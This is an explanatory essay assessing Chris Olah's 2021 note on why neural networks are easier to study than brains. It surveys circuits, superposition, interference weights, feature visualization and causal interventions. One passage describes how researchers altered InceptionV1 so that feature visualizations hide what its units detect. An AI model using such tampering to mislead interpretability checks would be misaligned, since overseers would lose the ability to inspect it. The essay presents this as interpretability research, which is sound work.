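# Chris Olah's "Interpretability vs Neuroscience" and how its claims have held up

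## What the 2021 note says and the research behind it

Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* is a short, informal essay about why an artificial neural network should be easier to understand than a brain. Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, researches interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. He posted the essay on his personal blog on 12 March 2021.

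Olah starts from the fact that many brilliant neuroscientists have worked on the human brain for decades and have only begun to understand it. Anyone who hopes for rapid progress on artificial networks therefore needs a reason to expect better results. Olah's reason is that researchers can do things to artificial networks that no neuroscientist can do to a brain. He lists six such advantages and a bonus, and says that researchers should exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible". If the argument works, it shows that interpretability is easier than neuroscience, but not how hard interpretability is.

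### Neurons, weights and circuits

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, for example the colour values of a photograph's pixels. Each later layer computes new numbers from those in earlier layers, and the last layer gives the answer, such as the probability that the photograph shows a beagle.

A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. To get that number, the computer multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

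activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the activations in the previous layer, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of zero. Inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 5. Inputs of 1 and 4 give a total of −2, so the activation is zero. A positive weight excites the neuron and a negative weight inhibits it. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The training process, not a person, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the network's answers fit its examples. As a result, a network can work well without the people who trained it knowing how.

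Most of Olah's examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents. A single neuron can represent a feature, as one in InceptionV1 does for cars, or several neurons can represent it together in fixed proportions. The researchers call such a combination a direction, because one can picture a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A circuit is a set of features and connecting weights that together carry out a computation. For example, wheel and window features that excite a car feature form a small circuit. A connectome, a term from neuroscience, is a map of which neurons in a brain connect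 to which.

### Six advantages and a bonus

Olah first compares recording from biological and artificial neurons. A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of neurons, with limited choice over which ones, and can present a limited number of stimuli. In an artificial network, Olah points out, a researcher can record every neuron's response to any number of inputs, and recordings over millions of natural stimuli are common. The recordings contain no noise, and a researcher who forgot to measure something can go back to exactly the same neurons the next day.

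Olah also counts access to the weights as an advantage over neuroscience. Neuroscientists are putting great effort into connectomes, but even a complete connectome would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. People who study artificial networks have all the weights and know the formula each neuron uses to compute its activation. Olah writes that, in principle, this gives them everything they need to work out how the network functions. He adds that researchers willing to look can read algorithms directly off the weights. This is the boldest claim in the note because it goes beyond having the weights to knowing what they mean.

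Weight-tying, which Olah thinks his colleagues underrate, means forcing many neurons to use the same weights. In a convolutional network, each neuron has a copy at every position in the image, so understanding one copy means understanding them all. Olah estimates that this often reduces the number of distinct neurons in early vision, the first stages of image processing, by a factor of 10,000 or more. He puts V1, the first visual area of the human cortex, at about 150 million neurons, and early vision in InceptionV1 at about 1,000, even on a very generous definition of "early". People can study a thousand neurons one at a time. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the brain's total includes neurons that do similar jobs at different places in the visual field. But those neurons are not exact copies of one another, so a neuroscientist cannot treat them as a single neuron.

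The next advantage is that researchers can better establish what causes an artificial neuron to fire. A neuron that fires at photographs of dogs might be detecting a dog's head, an ear, fur that parts in a certain way, or something that merely tends to appear near dogs. Olah thinks researchers cannot just write down two hypotheses and design an experiment to separate them, because they do not know the full range of things a neuron might plausibly detect. His remedy is feature visualization, which starts from random noise and keeps adjusting the image so that the neuron fires more strongly. Whatever appears in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, so a lone eye, for example, suggests that the neuron detects eyes rather than whole heads. Some neuroscientists have tried a similar method using an artificial network as a model of the biological neuron, but Olah doubts that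 this establishes as much, since the image may contain things that excite only the model.

Researchers can also intervene on an artificial network by ablating a neuron (switching it off), fixing its activation at any value, or editing individual weights. Optogenetics, which switches living neurons on and off with light, was a major advance for neuroscience, and Olah calls the same manipulation trivial in an artificial network. He says work on these interventions is in its early days and cites a few demonstrations, such as removing trees from generated images by ablating neurons.

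Finally, everyone can study the same model. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron cannot share it with a colleague and will soon lose access to it, because probes have to come out, animals die and neurons change. But every copy of InceptionV1 is identical, so Olah and his collaborators all know neuron 447 in layer 4c as a car detector. When a colleague at another institution posts neural network art, Olah can tell by eye which neurons it uses. He describes a shared web of thousands of "footholds", neurons that the group understands fairly well and whose connections it knows.

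The bonus is ethical. Olah cares intensely about animal welfare. He accepts that the benefits of research can outweigh animals' suffering, but feels fortunate not to have to make that judgement for each experiment. He adds that people should think critically about whether artificial networks might at some point become moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally. If they did, the bonus would shrink or vanish, and researchers would lose some of their freedom to ablate and edit networks at will, though Olah does not discuss this. He also mentions the more mundane benefit of not having to deal with an institutional review board, the kind of committee that approves research on human subjects.

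### What Olah hedges

Olah opens the note by saying he does not know "anything much about actual neuroscience". This is a little modest, since eight days earlier Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) had credited him in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* with helping to work through the neuroscience literature. That paper describes artificial neurons that resemble single neurons found in human patients, which respond both to pictures of a person and to the person's name. Still, Olah writes the neuroscience half of each comparison in the note as an outsider.

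He also calls reading algorithms off the weights "tricky". One difficulty is scale. In an interview from the same year, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said the largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (a network's parameters are mostly its weights). The largest language models of the time had hundreds of billions, several million times as many. He was optimistic about closing this gap, partly because recurring patterns can make many circuits simpler at once, but he accepted that scale was the main drawback of the approach.

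Olah's remaining hedge is what he calls an important caveat about regularization in feature visualization. Regularization means the extra constraints that researchers put on the optimization to make the image look less like noise. He leaves the details to an earlier tutorial. Those constraints also shape the image, so it is not strictly true that everything in the image is there because the neuron responded to it.

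### The research behind the note

By 12 March 2021, the date of the note, Olah had left OpenAI and was one of Anthropic's founders. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that its vice president of research, Dario Amodei, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" to start a new project, but did not name Olah. 80,000 Hours introduced him as having led OpenAI's interpretability team until that December, before he left to help start Anthropic, which dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. The article on multimodal neurons fits this account, since Goh and colleagues list OpenAI as the employer of most of the team and give no employer for Olah. Eleven weeks after the note, Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million funding round and named circuit-based interpretability among its team's earlier research. The note does not represent either company's views, since Olah states on his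 site that the blog should not be taken to reflect those of any organization he belongs to. He is still at Anthropic, where he leads interpretability research, according to Fortune (2026).

The work that gave him his confidence dates from the OpenAI years. It appeared in the Circuits thread, a series of articles in Distill, an online journal that Olah co-founded. *Zoom In* opened the series in March 2020, and in it Olah and colleagues made three claims:

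- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The authors call this universality.

"Zoom In" labels its three claims speculative and deliberately states them strongly. It cites the precedent of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

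The evidence for the claims was uneven. For features and circuits, Olah and colleagues had worked examples from InceptionV1, especially a family of neurons that detect curves. For universality, they had only what they called anecdotal evidence, a couple of low-level features that recurred in several vision models. Yet much depends on universality. If it holds, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on one model after another. If it mostly fails, they would have to pick a few models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year. The advantage of a shared model also depends on universality, since thousands of footholds in InceptionV1 are much more useful if other networks contain the same features.

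*Zoom In* also describes an obstacle that the note, a year later, does not mention. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things; one in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called such neurons a major challenge for their whole agenda.

Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, Olah and colleagues described interpretability as a field without a paradigm, whose members did not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. Some researchers wanted a benchmark to score interpretability methods, and others wanted to test the methods on users. *Zoom In* instead proposes following natural science, with researchers studying a network much as a biologist studies an organism and making empirical claims about it that could turn out to be false. Circuits suit this approach because they are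 small. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, and for a small enough circuit the prediction becomes a matter of mathematics. But a true statement about a dozen neurons covers very little of what the model does. Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, researchers might break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits, but they had not done it.

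This programme borrowed freely from neuroscience. Olah and colleagues used seven kinds of evidence to check what a neuron detects, and they describe several as classic methods of visual neuroscience. These include collecting the images that excite a neuron most, drawing artificial stimuli for it, and measuring its tuning curve, which shows how its response changes as the stimulus varies. They thanked neuroscientists for "hard-won lessons about methodological weaknesses in our work", and singled out the vision scientist Brian Wandell, who had pressed them in 2019 on tuning curves and the importance of studying neurons in families. The magazine The Transmitter describes the resulting field as "a sort of connectomics in artificial systems".

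Olah (2021) recalls in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, a rough note from that October, that he used to doubt the likeness between artificial and biological neural networks was more than superficial. He changed his mind because his group kept finding things that neuroscientists had already found. In the same passage he repeats that interpretability has many advantages over neuroscience, and names one, access to all the weights. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he was still telling neuroscientists at a conference in 2026 that language models are easier to study than brains.

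*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) made the comparison with the connectome five weeks before the note. It observes that a connectome tells neuroscientists only which weights are not zero, and that they might greatly value the access to weights that machine learning researchers already have. Olah also wrote the text of that article, so it isn't independent support for the note. But the article is more careful about how useful that access is. It compares the weights to the instructions in a compiled computer program, which are easy to print out but hard to follow because the variable names are gone. Researchers can observe every activation and every weight, Voss and colleagues write, and "the challenge lies in determining what those values represent".

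## Reading algorithms from the weights

The best evidence that people can read an algorithm off a network's weights comes from ten neurons in InceptionV1. They are in layer 3b, one of the early layers, and respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to curves at a different angle, and together they cover most of the circle. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) write that they expected to need a week to understand these neurons but spent months.

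### The curve detectors

Layer 3a, just before 3b, contains simpler curve detectors. A neuron in 3b takes input from the copies of each 3a detector in a 5 × 5 block of positions. So 25 weights connect one detector in 3a to one in 3b, and a researcher can display them as a small square image.

Olah and colleagues found that when the two detectors prefer similar orientations, the positive weights in the square form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. When the two prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way suppresses the neuron. Across detectors, the whole pattern rotates with the preferred orientation.

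These 25 numbers come from multiplying two sets of weights. InceptionV1 first passes the output of 3a through a narrow intermediate layer, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights into and out of that layer, ignoring the cut-off at zero between them. This can hide a strong connection. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of neurons that detect object boundaries from fine texture on one side of an edge and blur on the other, regardless of which side has the texture. Fine texture in a given spot excites such a neuron by one route and inhibits it by another, and the two influences cancel in the multiplied weights.

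The case for the curve detectors rests only partly on the weights. Of the seven kinds of evidence, four compare the neuron's inputs with its responses. The other three use the circuit: the weights leading into the neuron make sense as a way to detect curves, the neurons it feeds detect things like circles and spirals, and a circuit with hand-set weights behaves similarly.

This work also shows a limit to the value of unlimited recording. The team could have recorded activations without noise for a million more photographs, but someone would have had to look at the photographs. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, to check whether one of the ten neurons fired at curves. When it fired strongly, the image was nearly always a curve. But the neuron fires weakly far more often than strongly, and curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of its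 total output. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest partly to labelling errors, because many of the images he had marked as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves. After hundreds of images, he was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions.

Artificial drawings were more efficient. Some simple curves pushed the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation. The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" is a good description of these neurons, but it isn't enough to predict their exact response.

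The most demanding test was to build the circuit from scratch. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared this circuit with the original on artificial curves. The hand-made neurons approximated the original ones across a range of radii and orientations, but coped less well with changes of colour and texture. The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but much of it consists of rotated copies of the same pattern, so there is about fifty times less to explain.

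Writing such a circuit probably requires understanding the main algorithm. The result is weaker evidence that the team understood the rest of the circuit. The artificial curves tested exactly the properties that the explanation covered, and the weaker performance on colour and texture suggests that some of the many small weights the team left unexplained are useful.

The researchers also studied the neurons before the weights. Olah's slides divide reverse engineering into two steps, first correctly understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights between them. A curve of positive numbers in a 5 × 5 square means little to someone who doesn't yet know that the neurons at both ends detect curves. So *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* is right that one can read algorithms "directly off the weights" for this circuit, but only after a great deal of work on the neurons.

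### What weight-tying saves

Weight-tying makes that work on the neurons more manageable. The first layer of InceptionV1 has 64 channels, or kinds of neuron, each repeated on a grid of 112 by 112 positions:

112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 neurons

All the copies in a channel share their weights, so there are only 64 different neurons to understand. This reduces the number by a factor of 12,544, in line with Olah's "10,000x or even more". The factor is smaller in later layers because the grid is smaller. Layers 3a and 3b have 28 by 28 positions, which gives a factor of 784. Across the first five layers, about 2.2 million neurons reduce to 1,056, a factor of roughly 2,000.

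Those 1,056 neurons are evidently the "about 1,000" that Olah compares with the 150 million in human V1. Weight-tying accounts for most of the gap. Even if every copy of a neuron were counted separately, InceptionV1 would still have about 70 times fewer neurons in early vision than V1, because it is a smaller system.

In 2020 Olah estimated that his group had covered about 80% of these thousand neurons in early vision. They understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, which implies they understood only about a quarter of those beyond early vision. The later layers were still small enough to go through one neuron at a time, so the number of neurons can't have been the main problem there.

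Language models share weights too. Most are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and apply the same weights at every position. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer with 1,024 neurons that takes up to 1,024 tokens as input. On a full-length text, those neurons produce about a million activations (1,024 × 1,024), but there are still only 1,024 neurons to understand.

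Large models still have many different neurons after weight sharing. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has about 4.7 million (96 layers of 49,152 each), some 4,500 times as many as early vision in InceptionV1. Sharing across positions doesn't reduce the model's 175 billion parameters, because that figure already counts each shared weight once.

Copies of a neuron are also harder to treat as interchangeable in a transformer than in an image classifier. An early neuron in an image classifier receives input from a small patch, and its copies detect the same feature in other patches. A transformer neuron applies the same rule at every token, but a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Its input at the nine-hundredth token may therefore depend on any of the 899 before it, so researchers have a much wider range of inputs to consider.

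### Neurons with several meanings

Polysemantic neurons are the more serious obstacle. Neuron 55 in layer 4e, for example, responds to both cats and cars. It doesn't seem to be detecting a subtle property that they share, because the images that Olah and colleagues generated to excite it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things.

Neurons with several meanings make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The network may use only one of them, but the weight alone doesn't identify which.

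The layer after the car detector in 4c suggests why networks end up like this. It spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and proposed that it saves neurons while still letting later layers distinguish cars from dogs, as long as the two rarely appear together. A layer has plenty of room for this because, although n neurons allow only n directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n.

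If features are directions, researchers can try to recover them from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction representing one candidate feature, each f measures how active that feature is on the current input, and b is a constant. The candidate features usually outnumber the neurons several times over. Training penalizes the autoencoder for reconstructing x badly and for using large or numerous f's, so it learns to reconstruct each input from a few features. No one specifies the features in advance, so a person has to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

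*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to the network where the problem had first come up. The network's ten curve neurons left gaps at certain orientations. Gorton used autoencoders to find curve features in several of those gaps, spread across neurons so that no single neuron showed them. The autoencoders also split a "double curve" neuron, which responds to two very different orientations, mainly into two single-curve features and a left-over double one. The left-over feature shrank when Gorton increased the penalty on activity, so it was probably a flaw of the autoencoder.

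So the family of neurons that researchers had studied most closely was incomplete. Gorton presented these features as early examples, not a systematic survey. InceptionV1 splits its layers into parallel branches, and Gorton had trained the autoencoder for 3b only on the 5 × 5 branch, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. When Gorton later trained on all the branches together, even the feature most concentrated in that branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. The curve features were real, but an autoencoder trained on one branch could not find some others.

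### Connections that exist only on paper

A perfect list of features would still not make the weights readable. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to carry three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the next layer uses the same three directions, and the weights between the layers form an identity matrix, meaning that they copy each neuron's value across unchanged. (To keep the sums simple, let these neurons take negative values.) The connection from A to B is then the extent to which A, once copied, points along B: 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. The full set looks like this:

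| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| from B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| from C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The network is only copying its inputs, but someone who had identified all three features correctly would read this table as showing that each one inhibits the other two. The −0.5s, known as interference weights, are there because three features share two neurons. When A is active alone, B and C come out at −0.5, and a cut-off at zero removes them. When A and B are both fully active, each comes out at 0.5 instead of 1. A table of weights doesn't distinguish this interference from real inhibition, such as the negative weights between curve detectors of opposite orientation, which are part of the algorithm.

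Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the same effect in small trained networks, one of which represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. If W holds the feature directions, the connections are U = WᵀW, the same calculation as in the table. To separate real weights from interference, they removed each weight and measured how much worse the network did. They also trained a second copy from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

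In a more realistic version, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have worked. Testing every weight is impractical in a large model because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly present the note as preliminary, comparable to remarks at a lab meeting, but they suggest that interference weights may be "the fundamental bottleneck" to understanding a model's circuits in general, rather than its behaviour on one example. Olah wrote with much more confidence in 2021.

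Turner and colleagues then found such weights in a trained language model, the one-layer transformer with 1,024 neurons. When the model must predict the final E after ACETYLCHOLIN, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Both ends of this connection are tokens, so an imperfect list of features can't explain the weight.

The model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. Turner and colleagues ranked these connections by how much each affected the model's predictions. Deleting the bottom 70% raised the loss, a measure of prediction error that was about 3.3 at the end of training, by only 0.01. But keeping only 1%, roughly as many as the model has parameters, made performance much worse. In a random sample of connections, nearly half helped on average.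 Counting only connections with a statistically clear benefit still leaves tens of millions to interpret in a single-layer model.

A less strict standard gives a smaller number. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4% of the connections provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still more than twice the number of parameters in the model. Large weights are sometimes informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones pointed to plausible Chinese characters. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary but not enough, and that researchers probably need better units than the current features.

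### Other ways to make weights readable

One response is to train networks that are easier to read. Turner and colleagues describe work by Gao and colleagues, who force most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training and then isolate the circuit for each task. The resulting models are easier to interpret but less capable, though the trade-off improves with scale. When Drori repeated the experiment, some of the small circuits did not reflect what the model was computing. Even a perfect account of such a model would not explain the dense models people use.

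Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an ordinary trained model into components, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits the activations. Researchers look for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for each input. One version, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, tests which components matter by switching them off at random, and later work has extended it to small transformers, including GPT-2. The method can treat attention and ordinary neurons in the same way, which has been difficult for methods based on activations.

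It may also assume too much, because the weights for different jobs need not add up, as Olah, Turner and Conerly point out. If a network stores two features as opposite directions on a single neuron and has to double both, one weight of 2 does both jobs. That weight could be called a single component, but it is less clear what the components should be when features only partly share weights.

### How much wiring reveals

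Olah's comparison also assumes that neuroscientists can learn little from a map of connections without the weights, but in the fruit fly's visual system they can learn quite a lot. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a model network from the measured connectivity of 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways. The connectome did not supply the properties of individual neurons and synapses, so they used deep learning to adjust those properties until the network could detect motion in moving images. The model's predictions of neural activity agreed with experimental measurements from 26 studies.

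This result counts against a strong reading of Olah's second advantage, that neuroscientists can learn little about computation from a connectome without weights. Here the wiring and a task constrained the model enough for training to produce roughly the right behaviour in individual cells. The fly even has a form of weight-tying, since the same cell types repeat across the eye and the model gives every cell of a type the same parameters.

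But to make these predictions, Lappalainen and colleagues needed to know what the circuit was for as well as how it was wired. Biologists had long known that these pathways detect motion. For a brain region whose purpose is unclear, nobody would know what to train the model to do. The model also predicts neurons' activity without explaining it. It is an artificial network whose weights are all visible, but anyone who wants to know how it detects motion still has to work that out from the weights. That may be easier than in a language model, because the fly's neurons are sparsely connected. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that their method is more likely to succeed in sparse networks, and brains generally have sparser connections than the dense layers of a transformer.

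## Running causal experiments

Besides reading a network's weights, researchers can run experiments on it. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* covers two kinds of experiment in its fourth and fifth advantages. Researchers can construct an input to suit a chosen neuron, or change something inside the network and see what happens to the output.

### Making an image from noise

Feature visualization turns random noise into an image using the gradient, which measures how a tiny change to each pixel would change the neuron's activation. The computer shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, recalculates the gradient and repeats this many times.

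On its own this doesn't work. The tutorial that Olah's note refers to, *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes the result as "a kind of neural network optical illusion", full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron strongly. This is why researchers need regularization. In a simple form it is a penalty, and the computer looks for the image x that gives the highest value of

a(x) − λR(x)

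Here a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) measures how unnatural the image looks, and λ sets how heavily that counts.

A numerical example illustrates Olah's caveat about regularization. Suppose one image has an activation of 10 and a penalty of 6, while a smoother one has an activation of 9 and a penalty of 2. If the score is the activation minus λ times the penalty, and λ is 1, the images score 4 and 7. The method therefore selects the smoother image, even though the neuron responds to it less. The features that distinguish it from the first image are there because of the penalty.

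Researchers can choose among several penalties, each with its own drawbacks. Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels removes noise, but it also discourages sharp edges, which the neuron may be detecting. Researchers can also shift or rotate the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements remain. A learned model of what photographs look like gives the most realistic results, but it may then be unclear which parts of the picture come from the neuron and which from the model. A strong enough preference for realism also brings back the original problem, because realistic pictures of dog ears usually include the rest of the dog.

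Even a good image may show only part of what a neuron detects. For one neuron in layer 4a of InceptionV1, the method produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers asked for a varied set of images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture, and one of the photographs that excited it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. But asking for variety can introduce unrelated details, including eyes.

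### How much the images tell people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether images generated by feature visualization help people predict what neurons do. Participants saw reference images for one channel of InceptionV1 and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with photographs from the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. Photographs also worked better in a second experiment with 23 people, which found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. With a single reference image, the scores were 65% for generated images and 73% for photographs.

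This test was somewhat unfair to feature visualization, which is supposed to separate causes from things that merely accompany them. The test rarely required that distinction, since someone who wrongly believes that an ear detector detects whole dogs will still pick the right photograph nearly every time.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two versions of each, with a square patch covering a different place in each version. Participants had to say which version would activate the channel more. If generated images reveal what makes the channel fire, they should help people see which patch matters.

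The generated images helped a little. In an experiment with 323 people recruited online and more than 12,000 trials, participants scored 67% with generated images, 60% with no reference images, and between 66% and 67% with photographs or other alternatives. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and also found no clear advantage for generated images. These results count against the idea that the images make causes visible in a way photographs don't. They don't show that a team spending months on one family of neurons would learn nothing from the method, because such a team has much more to go on than people looking at nine pictures.

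In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that the images can also be misleading. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 containing a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images produced during feature visualization. A unit in this circuit could respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a doughnut. Disguising the whole last layer this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.146% to 68.744%. With another method, they made all 512 units in a layer of a different network produce nearly identical visualizations, with no loss of accuracy.

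Researchers normally study networks that nobody is likely to have tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unaltered InceptionV1. They generated images for the output units, each of which stands for a known class, and compared how the network processed these images and real photographs. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the network processed a generated image and photographs of the same class about as differently as it processed photographs of two different classes. The processing became more similar only in the last third. This is a serious problem for visualizations of output units. It matters less for early neurons such as the curve detectors, which the check did not cover and which have far fewer layers between them and the pixels.

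Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong prior knowledge of a function, the images that produce its highest and lowest values cannot guarantee even a rough prediction for a new input. This is because two functions can share those extremes and behave differently everywhere else. The proof rules out only a guarantee, and researchers who also study weights and photographs have more information than the proof allows for. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore and other methods to confirm, which is close to how Olah's group had studied the curve detectors.

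Work on language models mostly relies on other tools. Text consists of separate tokens, so researchers can't adjust a word slightly, as they can a pixel. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a common approach, which is to collect the passages that most strongly activate a feature and look for what they share. Another tool, the logit lens, translates an internal state into the output words it favours. Collecting passages provides only correlations, and the results depend on which text researchers search. In an experiment with BERT, a language model from 2018, people assigned very different meanings to the same direction when the examples came from different datasets. Researchers studying language models have therefore largely gone back to the kind of evidence that feature visualization was meant to improve on, and they depend on interventions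 to establish causes.

### Changing the network

Olah's note gives several examples of interventions. Hilton and colleagues ablated features in a game-playing agent so that it could no longer detect a particular enemy but kept its other skills. Cammarata and colleagues spliced their hand-made curve circuit into a model, which is a much larger edit than changing a few weights.

Activation patching, a common method for language models, replaces an internal state with one from another input. A researcher might run a model on "the capital of Italy is", save the activations at one point, and insert them while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that point carries information about the country. Steering raises or lowers a feature's activation by a chosen amount.

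Causal experiments on neural networks are as easy to run as Olah said. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls the situation almost the opposite of ordinary causal research, because the experimenter already knows the whole causal system and can run long chains of interventions quickly. But the right unit to intervene on remains unclear.

McGrath and colleagues also found that a clean ablation can be misleading. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, and measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's top answer before and after the ablation.

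When researchers removed a layer, later layers often made up for part of the loss. Suppose a layer adds 10 points to the score of the right answer. If later layers add 7 extra points when it is removed, the score drops by only 3, and someone who looks only at the output will conclude that the layer contributes 3 points instead of 10. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost score. Part of it came from another attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score and lowered it less when that answer was weaker.

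The model's training did not involve switching parts off at random, which might have explained why it could cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues could only guess at the reason. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) in several families of models and found compensation, using ordinary training text instead of a narrow set of facts. The size of the effect varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes the model overcorrected. Part of the cause was a normalization step near the output, whose scaling changes when a component is missing.

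Brains also compensate for damage, but researchers can observe the compensation more easily in artificial networks. The weights stay fixed, the compensation happens within a single forward pass, and researchers can compare every layer with and without the ablation. Ranking components only by the effect of removing them can be misleading, because compensation can hide how much a component normally contributes.

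Interventions can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common methods often do this. Sometimes it is harmless because later layers ignore the difference. But the unusual state may happen to produce the expected answer through a pathway that the network never normally uses. The experiment then appears to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour. Similarly, the artificial images in the doughnut visualization took a route through the network that photographs did not.

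Grant and colleagues adapted a training method that keeps altered states closer to natural ones, which makes harmful cases less likely but doesn't identify them. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), their work left open how to tell harmful departures from harmless ones, and a basic difficulty is that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

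### Why a model gave wrong answers

A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, shows how researchers can build a stronger case by combining several experiments. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, wrote 129 two-choice questions, and the model answered them all correctly. When they put a statement that the user intended harm before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what random guessing would give.

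The team first tested whether the statement had changed which answer the model represented as correct. It usually had not, since a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right answer in about 93% of cases. The team then examined the attention heads that normally select the answer. A head scores each earlier token by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from the earlier one, and takes more information from tokens with higher scores. If the model had selected the right answer and reversed it later, these heads would still have scored the right answer higher. They often scored the wrong one higher, which ruled out a late reversal.

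The interference came from a feature that is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. This feature, on the query side of these heads, combined with harm-detection features on the key side to lower the attention score. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. When Goel and colleagues steered that single refusal feature downwards, accuracy rose to 93%. Restricting the change to the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect.

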